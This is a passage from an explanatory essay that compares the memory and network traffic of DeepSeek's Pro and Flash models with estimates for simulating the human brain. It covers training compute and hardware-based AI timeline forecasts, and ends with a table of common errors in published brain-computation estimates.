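| Stored strengths or parameters read (TB/s) | 0.5 | 1.9 | 110–200 |
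| Long-distance traffic (GB/s) | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Total storage (TB) | 0.15 | 0.8 | 110–200 |

For the models, long-distance traffic means data that travels between GPUs when each selected expert is on a different GPU from the token. DeepSeek sends 3 bytes, counting both directions, for each of the 7,168 numbers that represent a token. The total across all experts and layers is 7.9 megabytes per token.

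On these figures, Pro reads about a hundredth as much data as a simulation of the brain would, and performs about 1/200 of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second. But at the chosen speed, Pro writes almost 40 words per second if a token is three-quarters of a word, while the expert typist described earlier types two. At the typist's speed, all of Pro's figures except storage would be about 19 times lower.

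Multiplying Pro's memory traffic by the V100's ratio of 100 operations per byte gives 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, almost 40 times the true number. The size of the error depends on how many people are using the model at once. If it serves 100 users and their tokens select experts at random, the batch uses about 79% of the experts. The GPUs then read about 640 gigabytes for 100 tokens, or 6.4 gigabytes per token instead of 37, and the overestimate shrinks to 6.5-fold. Each user still gets the same answers from the same number of operations, but with a sixth of the memory traffic.

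Long-distance traffic gives a better result. At 20,000 operations per byte, the network ratio of recent NVIDIA GPUs, Pro's traffic implies 7.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is only 1.6 times too high. But DeepSeek designed the model with such hardware in mind. It calculates that each byte sent to or from an expert supports 6,144 operations, twice the expert's width, and uses this to work out how much bandwidth the GPUs need. The brain wasn't designed around GPU hardware, so the close match for Pro doesn't show that the conversion works for brains.

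### What training adds

A copy of Pro with random parameters would read as many bytes and perform as many operations per token, but it would write nonsense. Pro's abilities come from training on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 10²⁵ operations, or 100 trillion times as many as Pro needs to write one token. At the speed in the table, Pro would take more than 60,000 years to perform the training operations.

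A brain's running speed also doesn't measure the computation that went into training it. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, a tenth as many as it took to train Pro. This doesn't include whatever evolution contributed before birth.

A model's ability also depends on its design. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of Flash outperformed the base version of an earlier model, V3.2, on most benchmarks, although Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods. For texts of a million tokens, Pro uses 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 does and a tenth of the cache, even though it uses more parameters per token.

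A smaller model can partly make up for its size by working longer on each problem. DeepSeek reports that Flash achieves results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger "thinking budget", meaning more tokens to work through a problem before answering. This raises its total traffic per problem but need not change its traffic per second. Flash still does worse on tests of knowledge, where having fewer parameters is a disadvantage.

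A single model can have more than one operation count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token to process a prompt and 16 billion to generate output.

The DeepSeek models do a lot of demanding intellectual work with far less traffic than the brain's. We can't infer from them how much traffic a machine would need to do everything a brain does, including controlling a body and continuing to learn.

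### Use in forecasts

People who forecast AI timelines can use communication estimates to find which resource a brain-sized simulation would run out of first. By the earlier calculations, a simulation would need at least 12 Rubin GPUs to match the brain's delivered traffic and hundreds to store its synapses. A forecaster who looked only at FLOP/s would conclude that one was more than enough, because a quarter of a Rubin provides 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

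*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) plots two decades of growth in computing speed, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth between chips, and finds that they have improved at different rates. At the rates that Ma and Patterson report for NVIDIA's GPUs, a 17-fold improvement takes about six and a half years for 64-bit arithmetic but ten for memory bandwidth. Hardware is therefore sufficient only when every resource meets its requirement, and communication or memory may be the last to do so.

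Forecasters shouldn't treat the TEPS figure and the mechanism count as independent estimates. Suppose each is uncertain by a factor of ten. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about five if their errors were independent, but wouldn't reduce it at all if both errors came entirely from the firing rate.

Estimating a date for human-level AI from hardware requires a separate estimate of training. Carlsmith wrote his study partly as an input to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of this kind. He warned that even if his best guesses were right, creating the software could be much harder than building a computer able to run it. An estimate based on communication doesn't measure that difficulty either.

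The table lists common errors in published estimates, with the size of each in the examples given earlier.

| Error | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Comparing source traffic with delivered traffic | 2,100- to 3,700-fold |
| Comparing the brain's average traffic with a machine's peak capacity | 100-fold, for an axon that fires once per second |
| Taking the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS from a single machine | About 60-fold |
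| Using a chip's peak 16-bit speed in place of its measured 64-bit speed on Linpack | About 25-fold, based on the H100s in Eagle |
| Treating every edge in a Graph500 score as a message | 5- to 16-fold |
| Using the energy outside the neocortex to raise both the synapse count and the firing rate | 2-fold |

The largest error, confusing source traffic with delivered traffic, is often the easiest to find, because an estimate based on the number of neurons usually measures source traffic, and one based on the number of synapses measures delivered traffic.
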